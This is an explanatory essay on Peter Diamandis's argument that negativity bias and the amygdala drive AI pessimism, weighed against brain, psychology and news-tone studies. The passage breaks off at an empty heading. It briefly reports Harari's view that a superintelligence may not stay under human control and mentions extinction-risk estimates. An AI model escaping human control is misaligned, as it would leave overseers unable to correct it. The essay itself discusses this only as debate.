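# Peter Diamandis's claim that negativity bias and the amygdala explain pessimism about AI

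## What Diamandis argues, from 2012 to 2026

Peter Diamandis is an entrepreneur and author who founded the X Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that offers large cash prizes for solving specific technical problems. He also co-founded Singularity University, which teaches executives and graduate students about fast-moving technologies. Since 2012 he has argued that people are more pessimistic about the future than the facts warrant, because the human brain evolved to look for threats and news outlets make money by catering to that tendency. More recently he has applied the same argument to fear of artificial intelligence.

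The argument uses two ideas from psychology and neuroscience. Negativity bias is the tendency for bad events or information to weigh more in attention, memory or judgement than equally strong good ones. The concept dates to the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman in 2001, according to CHIBE's *Here's Why Our Brain Always Tends To Think Of The Negatives*. A familiar example is remembering a stranger's unkind remark longer than a stranger's compliment. The amygdala is a small, almond-shaped cluster of neurons in each temporal lobe of the brain. It helps detect threats and, more generally, judge what matters. People with damage to it may feel no fear even in threatening situations, according to EBSCO's *Amygdala*.

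Diamandis moves between two fears about AI, and it often matters which one he means. AI pessimism, in the broad sense, is the expectation that AI will do more harm than good, whether through lost jobs, misuse or loss of control. AI doom is the narrower view that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stated this view bluntly in a 2025 book subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, which they and a colleague revisited in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026).

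### The argument in six steps

The original version of Diamandis's argument had little to do with AI. He presented it in February 2012 in a talk at the TED conference, *Abundance is our future*, which he opened with a montage of news announcers reporting famines, cartels, tsunami warnings and cyberattacks. He made the argument at more length that year in *Abundance*, a book written with the journalist Steven Kotler, which goes through all six of the steps below (Diamandis and Kotler, 2012). The talk covers the overloaded senses, the amygdala, the news and the record of progress in much the same words, but leaves out the contrast between ancestral and modern dangers (Diamandis, 2012).

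1. The senses take in too much. Every second they deliver more data than the brain can process, so the brain has to sort the critical from the casual.
2. The amygdala sorts first. Nothing matters more to the brain than survival, so incoming information goes first to the structure that looks for danger. Diamandis and Kotler call it an early-warning system that is hard to switch off once something has set it off.
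3. This arrangement suited ancestral threats, which were immediate. The stock example is a tiger in the bush. In a piece for Big Think, Diamandis attaches odds to it: someone who heard a rustle thought of a tiger and not the wind, and the one time in a hundred that it was a tiger, the reaction saved a life.
4. Modern dangers are mostly probabilistic. Terrorists might attack, or the economy might collapse. The amygdala cannot tell a possible danger from a present one, on this account, and it stays on alert until the threat has gone completely. A probability never goes completely, so the alarm never stops.
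5. The news sells to the alarm. Outlets compete for attention, and frightening stories win it, hence the old newspaper saying "if it bleeds, it leads".
6. People therefore misjudge a world that is getting better. Over the past century, Diamandis and Kotler write, child mortality fell by 90 percent and the average human lifespan doubled. Groceries cost a thirteenth of what they did in 1870.

Some of the supporting numbers are imprecise or inconsistent. Diamandis and Kotler invite readers to count the pessimistic articles in the *Washington Post*, and report that over 90 percent were pessimistic in their own count. The Big Think piece presents this as a general fact about newspapers and television. Real incomes triple over fifty years in the book but over a hundred in the talk. These problems do little to weaken the claim that living standards rose a great deal, which does not depend on the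 exact figure.

That same month, Harris (2012) interviewed the two authors by email for *Better and Better* and asked why people fail to notice good trends. They answered that people are "hard-wired not to notice", and added confirmation bias to negativity bias as an explanation. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking out and interpreting evidence in ways that fit what one already believes, so someone whom the news has made gloomy will keep finding reasons for gloom.

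Most steps in this argument would hold equally well in a world that was getting worse. An overloaded brain, an easily triggered amygdala and a press that depends on alarming news would make people gloomy there too, and they would be right. In *Abundance*, only the record of progress in the last step makes the gloom a mistake. The argument is therefore only as strong as the record for whatever people fear. The record on child mortality is long and well measured.

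The third and fourth steps also don't fit the conclusion well. A detector that mistakes the wind for a tiger ninety-nine times in a hundred is still a good detector if it keeps its owner alive, so a high rate of false alarms does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Probabilistic dangers are also still dangers. In the Big Think piece, Diamandis gives the example that "a pandemic might strike", and one did in 2020.

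### The turn to AI

In his 2012 TED talk, Diamandis listed AI alongside robotics and synthetic biology among the technologies that would bring abundance, and was delighted that IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. By September 2023 he was answering people who feared AI. That month he staged a debate with a "doomsday AI" on his podcast, Moonshots. His team had built the chatbot from pessimistic news sources alone, according to a summary of the episode, *1 on 1 With a Doomsday AI* (2023), and he answered its predictions of job loss, inequality and extinction with figures on child mortality and extreme poverty. Moonshots' own description of the episode, *1 on 1 with a doomsday AI*, lists a chapter on "The Problem With The News". His later blog post "Scaling Abundance" makes the link to negativity bias explicit, putting AI doom first in its list of examples of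 the bias gone wrong.

Others have made the same case. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, did so in *How 'Negativity Bias' Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which still acknowledges that many people will probably suffer real disruption.

In spring 2026 Diamandis and Kotler published a second book on the theme, *We Are as Gods*, and Diamandis used a new phrase in a round of interviews. He told the writer and podcaster James Altucher that the next global crisis would be an "emotional pandemic of fear" (The James Altucher Show, *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic*, 2026). According to Altucher's *The Next Big Pandemic*, the fear is about jobs and AI, and Diamandis now blames Hollywood (*Terminator*, *Black Mirror*, *Ex Machina*) as well as the news. In response, he launched another prize, the Future Vision XPRIZE, with $15 million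 to fund a hopeful film in the manner of *Star Trek*.

Altucher, who likes Diamandis and has had him on the show ten times, said he did not think the fears about jobs were ridiculous. Diamandis replied that people also panicked in the Industrial Revolution, and then learned to run the machines. He said most people do not love their jobs and work because they need groceries and insurance, so AI could free them to do what they would rather do. He also said everyone now has tools that can affect a billion lives, and that these tools will only get easier to use. Altucher was still "wrestling with it" afterwards. He accepted Diamandis's view of where AI is heading, but worried about the transition and about the labourer in Ohio who is not going to start directing AI agents tomorrow.

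None of the three replies relies on the amygdala or includes a claim that the jobs are safe. Altucher reports that, in the same conversation, Diamandis passed on a forecast in which companies shrink to a fifth of their present headcount, four to ten times as many new ones start up, and governments send out cheques of about $3,000 a month. A worker who hears that and feels afraid has not mistaken something harmless for a danger. The worker and Diamandis disagree about what comes after the job goes, and how soon.

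### Two newsletters in November 2026

By the autumn the loudest warnings were coming from inside the AI companies. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. Franzen (2026), a sceptic, describes these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

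In his newsletter of 9 November, *We've Seen This Before… Many Times*, Diamandis (2026) puts the alarm in historical perspective. He says every generation thinks its own crisis is the worst, an instinct he calls human and "usually wrong". He then ranks two and a half centuries of American upheaval, scoring each technological disruption out of ten on each of four criteria: damage to jobs, public backlash, fear, and speed and breadth. He says the scores are his own judgement and invites readers to argue with them.

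| Disruption | Diamandis's score out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Railroads and national industrial networks, about 1850–1894 | 35 |
| Textile mills and the factory system, about 1820–1860 | 34 |
| Farm mechanization, about 1900–1970 | 32 |
| Electrification and the assembly line, about 1900–1950 | 31 |
| Computers and industrial robots, about 1980–2010 | 30 |
| Nuclear age, about 1945–1986 | 29 |
| AI and robotics, 2025–2026 | 28 |

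AI's seventh place depends mostly on its low score for job disruption. It gets ten points for adoption, eight for fear, six for backlash and only four for job disruption, on the grounds that measured job losses have so far been modest. If that four became a ten, the total would be 34, level with the textile mills in second place. The ranking compares the finished effects of railroads and tractors with the first two years of AI, whose effects are still developing. People who are afraid of AI mostly fear what it will do later, so a low score for damage to date doesn't address their concern.

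The newsletter has even less to offer on AI doom. Diamandis writes that the nuclear age was a time of existential fear, which he calls "a different category of technological dread" from worry that a chatbot will take over one's draft emails. The two fears no doubt differ, but Hubinger had been talking about extinction two months earlier, and the natural comparison for that is nuclear weapons.

Diamandis (2026) wrote the 30 November newsletter, *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, after watching a conversation between Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari about whether humans can keep control of a superintelligence. The opening repeats that the brain evolved for survival and that the amygdala is "exquisitely sensitive" to threats, but omits the claim, prominent in 2012, that all information passes through the amygdala first. Instead, Diamandis argues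 that fear impairs thinking. He cites the Yale neuroscientist Amy Arnsten for the finding that stress chemicals such as norepinephrine and cortisol take the prefrontal cortex, which plans and solves complex problems, "offline" and strengthen the amygdala's more primitive responses. He says frightened people think about the next few minutes, and he wants them to think about the next few decades. He adds that motorcyclists steer towards whatever they stare at, and that a civilisation that stares at dystopias will likewise steer towards them.

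Next he responds to three of Harari's points. Harari had said that the labs expect to create gods who will be their slaves, and that real gods would not stay slaves. Diamandis calls this a false dichotomy, since a superintelligence could have its own interests and still support human flourishing, much as a mother does with an infant (a comparison he borrows from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton). He says the same of the idea that abundance will go either to AI or to humanity, because an AI that wanted more energy would have reason to help build fusion plants, and cheap energy would help everyone. These replies show only that a good outcome is possible, and Diamandis does not present them as evidence that it is likely. Harari's third point is that a superintelligence is unlikely to stay under the control of far less intelligent humans. Diamandis answers "Maybe", then says that control alone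 was never the goal and that the goal has to be alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

The rest of the newsletter is a list of things for labs and governments to do. Several could have come from people whom Diamandis would once have filed under doom:

- Pace the frontier deliberately, without slamming on the brakes. He backs a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that every lab track one shared measure of how well its models predict text, and commit not to pass common limits on it until the ability to monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. He also likes Elon Musk's idea that rival labs should test each other's models before release.
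- Publish, every quarter, the share of computing power that each lab spends on alignment. OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023. Diamandis says he hears many chief executives raising the alarm and would like to hear what they are doing about it.
- Give every frontier model a single, standardised alignment score from independent evaluators. He notes that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave its top mark in summer 2026 to Anthropic, and that the mark was a C+.

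This is a change in Diamandis's position on pace, though not on fear. According to an earlier Robb Report profile, he acknowledged that technological acceleration has no "velocity knob". On 30 November, he asked the labs to create a way to control the pace.

### Three claims that run together

Between 2012 and 2026, Diamandis claims, or seems to claim, that fear is exaggerated, that it is harmful, and that the dangers behind it are not real. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true while the others were false.

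Diamandis does not claim that the dangers of AI are unreal, though readers could easily think he does. Even in the TED talk he says of climate change, species extinction and water shortage that "we surely do" have such problems. He adds that humans are good at seeing problems far in advance and eventually "knock them down", which implies that worrying is useful. In the interview with Harris, he and Kotler expect "big bumps" on the way to abundance. His request on 30 November for shared limits on frontier models also implies that he thinks the danger is real. He comes closest to denying danger in *Abundance*, where he and Kotler write that the brain believes it is under siege although the industrialised world "has never been safer". That statement was about 2012, and about dangers with a long statistical record.

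The main claim of *Abundance* and the TED talk is that fear is exaggerated, and Diamandis repeats it in "Scaling Abundance" and on 9 November. Supporting that claim requires comparing how bad people think things are with how bad they turn out to be. Anyone can do this for poverty or child mortality, but the outcomes of advanced AI do not exist yet, and a ranking of past disruptions is a weak substitute for them.

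The claim behind the "pandemic of fear" is that fear is harmful, and most of the opening of the 30 November newsletter relies on it. That claim could be entirely right whether or not the fear is justified. A pilot who panics flies badly even when the engine really is on fire. Diamandis blurs the two questions when he introduces his quarrel with Harari, writing that Harari's framings deserve a challenge because "they feed the very fear we need to overcome". That is an objection to the effect of what Harari said. Diamandis disputes its truth afterwards, and a worried reader would want to check those later objections.

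## What experiments show about the amygdala and negativity bias

Whether Diamandis is calling fear of AI exaggerated or harmful, he attributes it to a brain that evolved to notice threats. Experiments support parts of that account. The amygdala responds to danger, sometimes before a person is aware of any, and people react more strongly to bad news on average. But Diamandis gives the amygdala too large a role, and the average reaction to bad news is small. People also have a well-documented tendency to be too hopeful about their own futures.

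### Where sensory information goes

According to the review *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder* (2025), the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, sends sensory signals both to the amygdala and to the cortex, the outer layer that handles perception and reasoning. The cortex therefore doesn't have to wait for the amygdala to pass signals on. This contradicts the 2012 version of the argument, in which everything the senses take in goes to the amygdala first.

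Diamandis is right that the amygdala can react without conscious thought. When researchers flash a threatening image too briefly for people to notice, amygdala activity rises and the body responds, but people report no fear. In "blindsight", damage to the visual cortex removes conscious sight on one side, yet threats on that side still activate the amygdala. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine discuss both findings in their 2016 paper *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*. They conclude that amygdala activity cannot be the same thing as feeling afraid, because the amygdala can be active while a person feels no fear, and this complicates Diamandis's claim.

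LeDoux and Pine propose two systems instead. One, which lies mostly beneath the cortex and includes the amygdala, detects threats and produces defensive responses such as freezing, fleeing and a racing heart. The other lies mostly in the cortex and produces the conscious feeling of fear, using the same circuits for attention and working memory that support any other conscious experience. The amygdala contributes to the feeling indirectly, for example by arousing the body. They also note that people's reports of fear match their bodily responses poorly, which would be odd if a single circuit produced both. The review *Understanding Emotions* recounts that LeDoux once wrote of a "fear system" that included the amygdala and later said he was wrong to use the term.

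They also reserve "fear" for immediate or imminent harm and use "anxiety" for harm that is uncertain or far off, so most worry about AI would count as anxiety. They link the amygdala to present threats and a separate structure, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, to uncertain ones. By that account, the amygdala is the wrong part of the brain to explain reactions to the modern dangers Diamandis calls "probabilistic".

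Diamandis may not be as wrong as that suggests. Didier, Grogans and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, report no evidence that the brain divides fear and anxiety so strictly. Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington objected to the two-system view in a letter, *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine’s Two-System Framework for Fear*, arguing that it would reverse real progress in treating anxiety. They have since argued that a single "fear generator" produces the bodily, behavioural and emotional responses to danger. If they are right, the amygdala could play a larger part in producing fear than LeDoux now thinks.

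The idea of an alarm that never stops is harder to defend. The defensive response to a learned threat fades when harm stops following it. Psychologists call this extinction, and connections from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus to the amygdala regulate it. In healthy people, parts of the cortex also reduce amygdala activity, and LeDoux and Pine note that this ability is weaker in people with anxiety disorders. An amygdala that stays on alert for years because the economy might collapse sounds more like a sign of an anxiety disorder than a normal human trait.

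### People without a working amygdala

Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested whether people need an amygdala to feel fear by studying three women with extensive damage to theirs. One of them, known as SM, had felt no terror since adolescence, when a rare disease damaged her amygdala. Snakes, spiders, haunted houses and a robber with a knife did not frighten her. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes the experiment. The team asked each woman to take one deep breath of a gas containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, a standard way to cause brief panic in the laboratory.

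All three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. The researchers concluded that intense fear can arise outside the amygdala, at least when the danger signal comes from inside the body. They also suggested that a healthy amygdala may normally suppress panic.

While they waited for the breath, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their heart rates went up, but the three patients showed no fear. Dread of something that has been announced but hasn't happened yet is much closer to worry about AI than suffocation is. In this experiment, that dread seemed to depend on the amygdala, which supports Diamandis's claim, though three people is a tiny sample. The experiment doesn't help him show that the dread was mistaken, because the three people who felt none were all about to panic.

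Lindquist and her colleagues (2016) pooled 397 brain imaging studies, with 914 experimental comparisons and 6,827 participants, to find out how the brain represents pleasant and unpleasant feelings. They found that most regions of the limbic system, which includes the amygdala, were not specific to either kind, although some may be more active during unpleasant feelings. So if someone's amygdala became active while they read about AI, the scan alone would not show whether they were frightened or fascinated.

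### How much more bad news weighs

Psychologists infer negativity bias from what people notice, remember and choose, so the case for it does not depend on the amygdala. Two large reviews gathered the evidence in 2001, one by Rozin and Royzman and the other by Roy Baumeister and colleagues. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* quotes Rozin and Royzman's definition of the bias as resting on "both innate predispositions and experience". Even young infants attend to negative information more than positive, which supports the innate part. Members of a community that feels threatened may also learn to expect bad news. Diamandis mostly gives the evolutionary explanation, but some people may be gloomy because of what has happened to them.

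In 2019, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir published the best-known test of negativity bias in responses to news. Earlier studies had relied mostly on white American college students, so they recruited 1,156 people in 17 countries, some in Ghanaian marketplaces and some in a shed on an Indian construction site. Each person watched seven BBC World News reports in random order while sensors recorded heart rate and skin conductance. Skin conductance rises when people sweat even slightly more, so researchers use it to measure arousal.

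On average, people reacted more to the negative reports. But the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019) says only a slight majority had a negativity bias. About two in five participants showed no bias or reacted more to positive news. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* adds that the bias was not statistically significant in every country.

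Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) report the size of the effect in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*. In the original data, footage one standard deviation more negative shifted skin conductance by about 0.04 of a standard deviation, and the effect was significant in nine of the 17 countries. When they repeated the experiment in the Netherlands, with 97 people and four of the original clips, the effect was less than half as large, and they could not distinguish it from either zero or the original result. The two datasets together still gave a small positive effect.

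The Dutch team also asked people how they felt. The negative clips, about a fire in a Peruvian town and food shortages in Niger, made people feel worse and tensed the muscle that lowers the eyebrows. Yet people found the positive clips, about zoo gorillas going into the wild and an 11-year-old making stop-motion films, more arousing. They rated them 6.45 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.76 for the negative clips. Skin conductance had almost no correlation with reported arousal (0.03). LeDoux and Pine describe the same mismatch between body and feeling, and it makes skin conductance a poor guide to how frightened someone would say they were.

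More recent work suggests that some of the variation between people is lasting. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed roughly 25,000 users of the SmartNews app for six months and found stable personal differences in how strongly they favoured negative stories. *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* describes surveys in the United States, Canada and Sweden which also found that some of these differences persist, although circumstances matter too. A bias built into every human brain could make the whole population somewhat gloomier about AI, but it could not explain why some people are terrified of AI while others look forward to it.

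### Optimism, and what threat does to it

Tali Sharot, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London and MIT, studies optimism bias, which works in the opposite direction from negativity bias. It is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than the evidence supports, and it comes partly from how people respond to information about their own risks. Suppose someone puts their chance of being burgled at 40 percent and then learns that the rate for people like them is 30 percent. People tend to revise their estimates accordingly after good news like this. If they had guessed 20 percent, the same figure would be bad news, and they would tend to revise less than they should.

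In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues, including Sharot, tested whether fear changes this. They analysed results from 35 people in London. They told 19 of them that at the end they would be filmed giving a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. These people saw the room with the panel's chairs set out, and had 30 seconds to attempt six hard maths problems. The other 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems. Nobody actually had to give the speech.

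Everyone then estimated their chances of suffering 40 misfortunes, such as burglary and card fraud, saw the real rate for each, and estimated again. Their first estimates were not significantly higher or lower than the real rates. The researchers measured how closely each person's revisions tracked the size of their original errors. In the calm group, revisions tracked good news (a real rate lower than the person's estimate) more closely than bad. That difference disappeared in the threatened group, whose revisions tracked good news about as closely as the calm group's did, and bad news more closely. The same pattern appeared among 28 Colorado firefighters who did the task online while on duty. The more anxious they said they were, the more bad news changed their estimates.

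This result partly supports Diamandis. Feeling threatened by a speech made people more responsive to bad news, even on an unrelated subject like burglary. People made anxious by the news might therefore take warnings about AI more seriously. But the threatened group lost an optimistic slant and became more even-handed, rather than favouring bad news over good, so it is hard to say that fear distorted their judgement.

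The experiments were small and dealt with personal risks. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), Garrett and Sharot found that optimistic updating holds up well for people's own risks, but that prior beliefs could explain why it also seems to appear in their estimates for the population. It may therefore have some bearing on whether workers expect to lose their jobs to AI, but much less on whether they expect AI to harm humanity. Some researchers have claimed that optimistic updating does not exist. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), Garrett and Sharot reported that it held up in three further tests and argued that the critics' methods were flawed. Sharot is an author of all three papers, so the defence comes from the researchers with the largest stake in the idea.

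The speech experiment also bears on Diamandis's newer claim that fear impairs thinking, for which he cites Amy Arnsten. The basic chemistry he describes is plausible. *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder* reports that a brainstem nucleus called the locus coeruleus releases norepinephrine, which raises alertness and acts with the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex to amplify fear, while the prefrontal cortex normally moderates the amygdala. But Garrett's threatened volunteers were measurably anxious, and they remembered the figures as well as the calm group and learned from them at least as well. Changes in cortisol, one of the two stress chemicals Diamandis names, did not predict how they handled bad news. Waiting to give a speech is fairly mild stress, and severe stress could well take the prefrontal cortex "offline", as he puts it. To explain the public's views on AI this way, he would still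 need to show that people thinking about AI are under stress that severe.

### From a reaction to a forecast

A reaction to bad news can explain AI pessimism only if it changes what people believe will probably happen. In *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, Garcia Campos and Lempert (2025) tested a related question, whether bad news changes people's willingness to gamble, in two experiments with 74 and 229 people. Half watched a news video about a car crash and half watched one about train schedules. Everyone then chose repeatedly between a certain $5 and a gamble on a larger sum, sometimes knowing the odds and sometimes with a grey bar hiding part of them.

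The crash video reliably put people in a worse mood, but it made no significant difference to their choices. In the larger experiment, both groups took the gamble about 48 percent of the time when they knew the odds. When they didn't know the odds, the crash group gambled 41 percent of the time and the other group 43 percent, a gap that could easily be chance.

The money was hypothetical, and a car crash is unrelated to a gamble. Garcia Campos and Lempert suggest that a bad mood may affect a decision only when people mistake it for a feeling about the decision itself. That mistake would be easier to make with AI, because the frightening story is about the same thing people are judging. They also cite earlier research in which people who read a negative story about death then judged all causes of death more probable. This is very close to the distortion Diamandis has in mind, and it supports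 his claim better than any of the evidence about the amygdala.

Sharot makes the connection to AI herself in Aventine's *AI Doomerism Has Gone Mainstream* (2026). She says that people drift towards pessimism when a situation is ambiguous and stressful and they feel they have little control over it. People who feel that way about AI may be right that they have little control. Under threat, she adds, people become hyper-vigilant about negative information and often look for more. She is an expert applying her field to a new subject. The experiments on news clips, burglary estimates and gambles did not measure opinions about AI, and the brain studies did not compare those opinions with amygdala activity.

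The timescales also differ greatly. The clips in the Dutch experiment averaged less than two minutes, and in the original 17-country data the effect of negative footage on skin conductance weakened as a clip went on. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, by contrast, was a considered judgment about a subject he works on full time. He could still be biased. To find out, researchers would have to follow how people like him form and revise their estimates over months or years, and compare those estimates with what happens.

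## What studies of headlines and news coverage show

Diamandis says that people give "10 times more attention" to negative news than to positive news, and that negative stories outnumber positive ones by ten to one. Neither figure seems to come from a published study. The ten-to-one ratio may be a version of the informal *Washington Post* count in *Abundance*, which put pessimistic articles at 90 percent, or nine for every other article. In the passage, which the blog post *Catering to the amygdala* reprints, Diamandis and Kotler don't report how many articles the count covered, on what date, or what made an article pessimistic.

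In a much larger count, the Stanford neuroscientist Brian Knutson and his colleagues used software to score the emotional tone of nearly 30 million Twitter posts by more than 180 news organisations between 2011 and 2020. The organisations posted almost twice as much negative content as positive, according to Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024), while individual users posted more positive content than negative. On this evidence, Diamandis is right that news coverage is more negative than positive, but his ratio is about five times too high.

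Diamandis is also right that news organisations have reasons to favour negative stories. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, editors have long preferred negative events for front pages, and broadcasters lead with crime because it holds an audience. How much audience a negative story gains is a separate question, and one website's records provide unusually good evidence on part of it.

### The Upworthy trials

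Upworthy, which started in 2012, became very popular by tuning its headlines for social media. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, then picked the most promising and showed them to visitors at random. Because the story stayed the same, researchers could later separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the events.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variations in total. They removed trials with only one headline, which left 12,448 trials and 53,699 headlines. They then used a standard word list to count positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "awful".

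For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent. That rate, the share of people shown a headline who click on it, averaged 1.39 percent, or 139 clicks for every 10,000 times a headline was shown. One more negative word would bring that to about 142. If negative wording drew ten times the clicks, the total would be 1,390, close to the highest rate that any headline in the trials reached. Headline length had a larger effect than negative wording. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the odds of a click by about 4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the same increase in the share of negative words.

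A difference of three clicks in 10,000 can still matter to a business that shows its headlines hundreds of millions of times. The effect also appeared at a site that marketed itself as a source of positive news, which its readers presumably wanted. The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy, which would now include much of the coverage of AI.

The results for particular emotions fit Diamandis's claim less well. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words linked to sadness, anger and fear would all attract clicks. A one-standard-deviation increase in sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7 percent, but the same increase in fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7 percent, and the result for anger was inconclusive. If people click on bad news because their brains are scanning for threats, frightening words should attract the most clicks. Joshua Benton raises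 this puzzle in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023). Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may influence what people share in public more than what they read in private.

After publication, Matias (2024), a Cornell researcher who helped create the Upworthy archive, reported that random assignment had probably failed in 22 percent of its tests. His best guess is that a web cache showed everyone the same headline until it expired, then switched to another. Robertson's team repeated the analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

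Stuart Soroka's 17-country study found wide differences in how people react to bad news. He suggested in the Los Angeles Times that outlets could change the mix of good and bad stories and still keep an audience.

### Clicking and sharing

In *Technology Solved Scarcity*, a summary of *We Are as Gods*, Kotler and Diamandis correctly report the Upworthy result as a rise in clicks of two to three percent per negative word. Just before that, they write that social media users are "twice as likely to click on negative news", citing a recent study from Cambridge. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because at 2.3 percent per word, a headline would need about 30 negative words to double its clicks. The average headline has about half that many words in total.

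The Cambridge study appears to be *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), in which Watson, van der Linden and colleagues measured sharing, not clicking. They counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to 95,282 articles published between 2019 and 2021 by the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*. Users were 1.91 times as likely to share negative articles. Negative articles got 98 percent more posts on Facebook and 34 percent more on Twitter.

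Sharing may matter more than clicking to Diamandis's argument, because it affects what other people see. But Watson and colleagues did not assign articles at random. They adjusted for differences between articles, but a negative article often reports a different event from a positive one, and perhaps a more important one. Negativity also increased sharing more when an article was about the other side's politicians, which looks more like hostility than fear. Earlier research was mixed. For example, positive *New York Times* articles were more likely to make the paper's "most emailed" list, and in a Dutch sample a positive tone predicted sharing better than a negative one.

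In *AI Negativity Bias*, the newsletter writer Sahil Bloom uses the 2.3 percent figure to explain why AI doom stories spread so far, including an article on lost jobs that reached 85 million views on X, formerly Twitter. Three extra clicks in 10,000 can't account for that. Resharing might account for more of it, since small advantages can compound as a post spreads. When Watson and colleagues added retweets to their count, the advantage of negative articles on Twitter rose from 34 to 61 percent. Even that increase falls far short of explaining why one article reaches 85 million views while thousands of equally gloomy ones reach almost nobody.

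### The tone of AI news

Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found more optimism about AI than pessimism, according to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025). *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that they also found growing worry about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in healthcare. Garvey and Maskal (2020) likewise found that AI news was not mostly negative. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) compares that result with its own finding that most science news is positive. Both early studies came before ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 and changed both the technology and the amount written about it.

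Several newer analyses cover the years since. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examines 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) is narrower, covering 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of headlines around the world. The most useful comparison is in *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), which used two language models to rate 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East.

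| AI coverage | Share negative |
|---|---|
| Headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 (*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*) | 5% |
| Articles in China, India and the Middle East, 2022–2024 (Piper and Pearman) | 13–15% |
| Articles about AI in Danish companies, 2025 (Constructive Institute) | 21% |
| Headlines in the Global North (*The guarded engagement loop*) | about 24% |
| Articles in North America, 2022–2024 (Piper and Pearman) | 33% |

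The studies' methods differ too much for the table to rank countries by how negative their coverage is. A low negative share doesn't always mean positive coverage, because many headlines are neutral. Positive items outnumbered negative ones in the first study, by 18 percent to 5, and in the Danish one, by 47 to 21. In the global study, negative headlines outnumbered positive ones. Still, the highest negative share is one article in three, far below 90 percent.

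Piper and Pearman also rated 4,000 articles from their searches that were not mainly about AI. In North America, 41 percent of these were negative, compared with 33 percent of the AI articles. This supports Diamandis's general complaint, since North American news is gloomier than news elsewhere, but AI gets less negative coverage than other subjects. North American AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely than others to imply a lesson of caution. The gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for the generally darker tone, so a little of the caution seems specific to AI. Language models made all these judgements, and they could conceivably rate articles about AI too leniently.

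The evidence is mixed on whether coverage of AI has become more negative. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* found that coverage in ten technology outlets, including *Wired* and *The Verge*, stayed generally positive up to July 2024, but both positive and negative language increased after ChatGPT's launch. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical between 2020 and 2023 than people had assumed. Coverage in the Chilean digital press became more optimistic, as the title of *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press before and after the launch of ChatGPT: From concern to optimism* indicates.

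One reason for the friendly tone is that so much AI news comes from people who sell AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI in 2018 centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. *Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage in three American dailies was generally cautious, but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Carma, a media analysis company, studied 37 markets in 2025 and found that chief executives were the most visible commentators on AI and the most consistently positive. Audiences focused more on safety, misuse and cybersecurity than the coverage did, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. If Carma is right, people's worries about AI do not come simply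 from the news.

### Why one resignation spread

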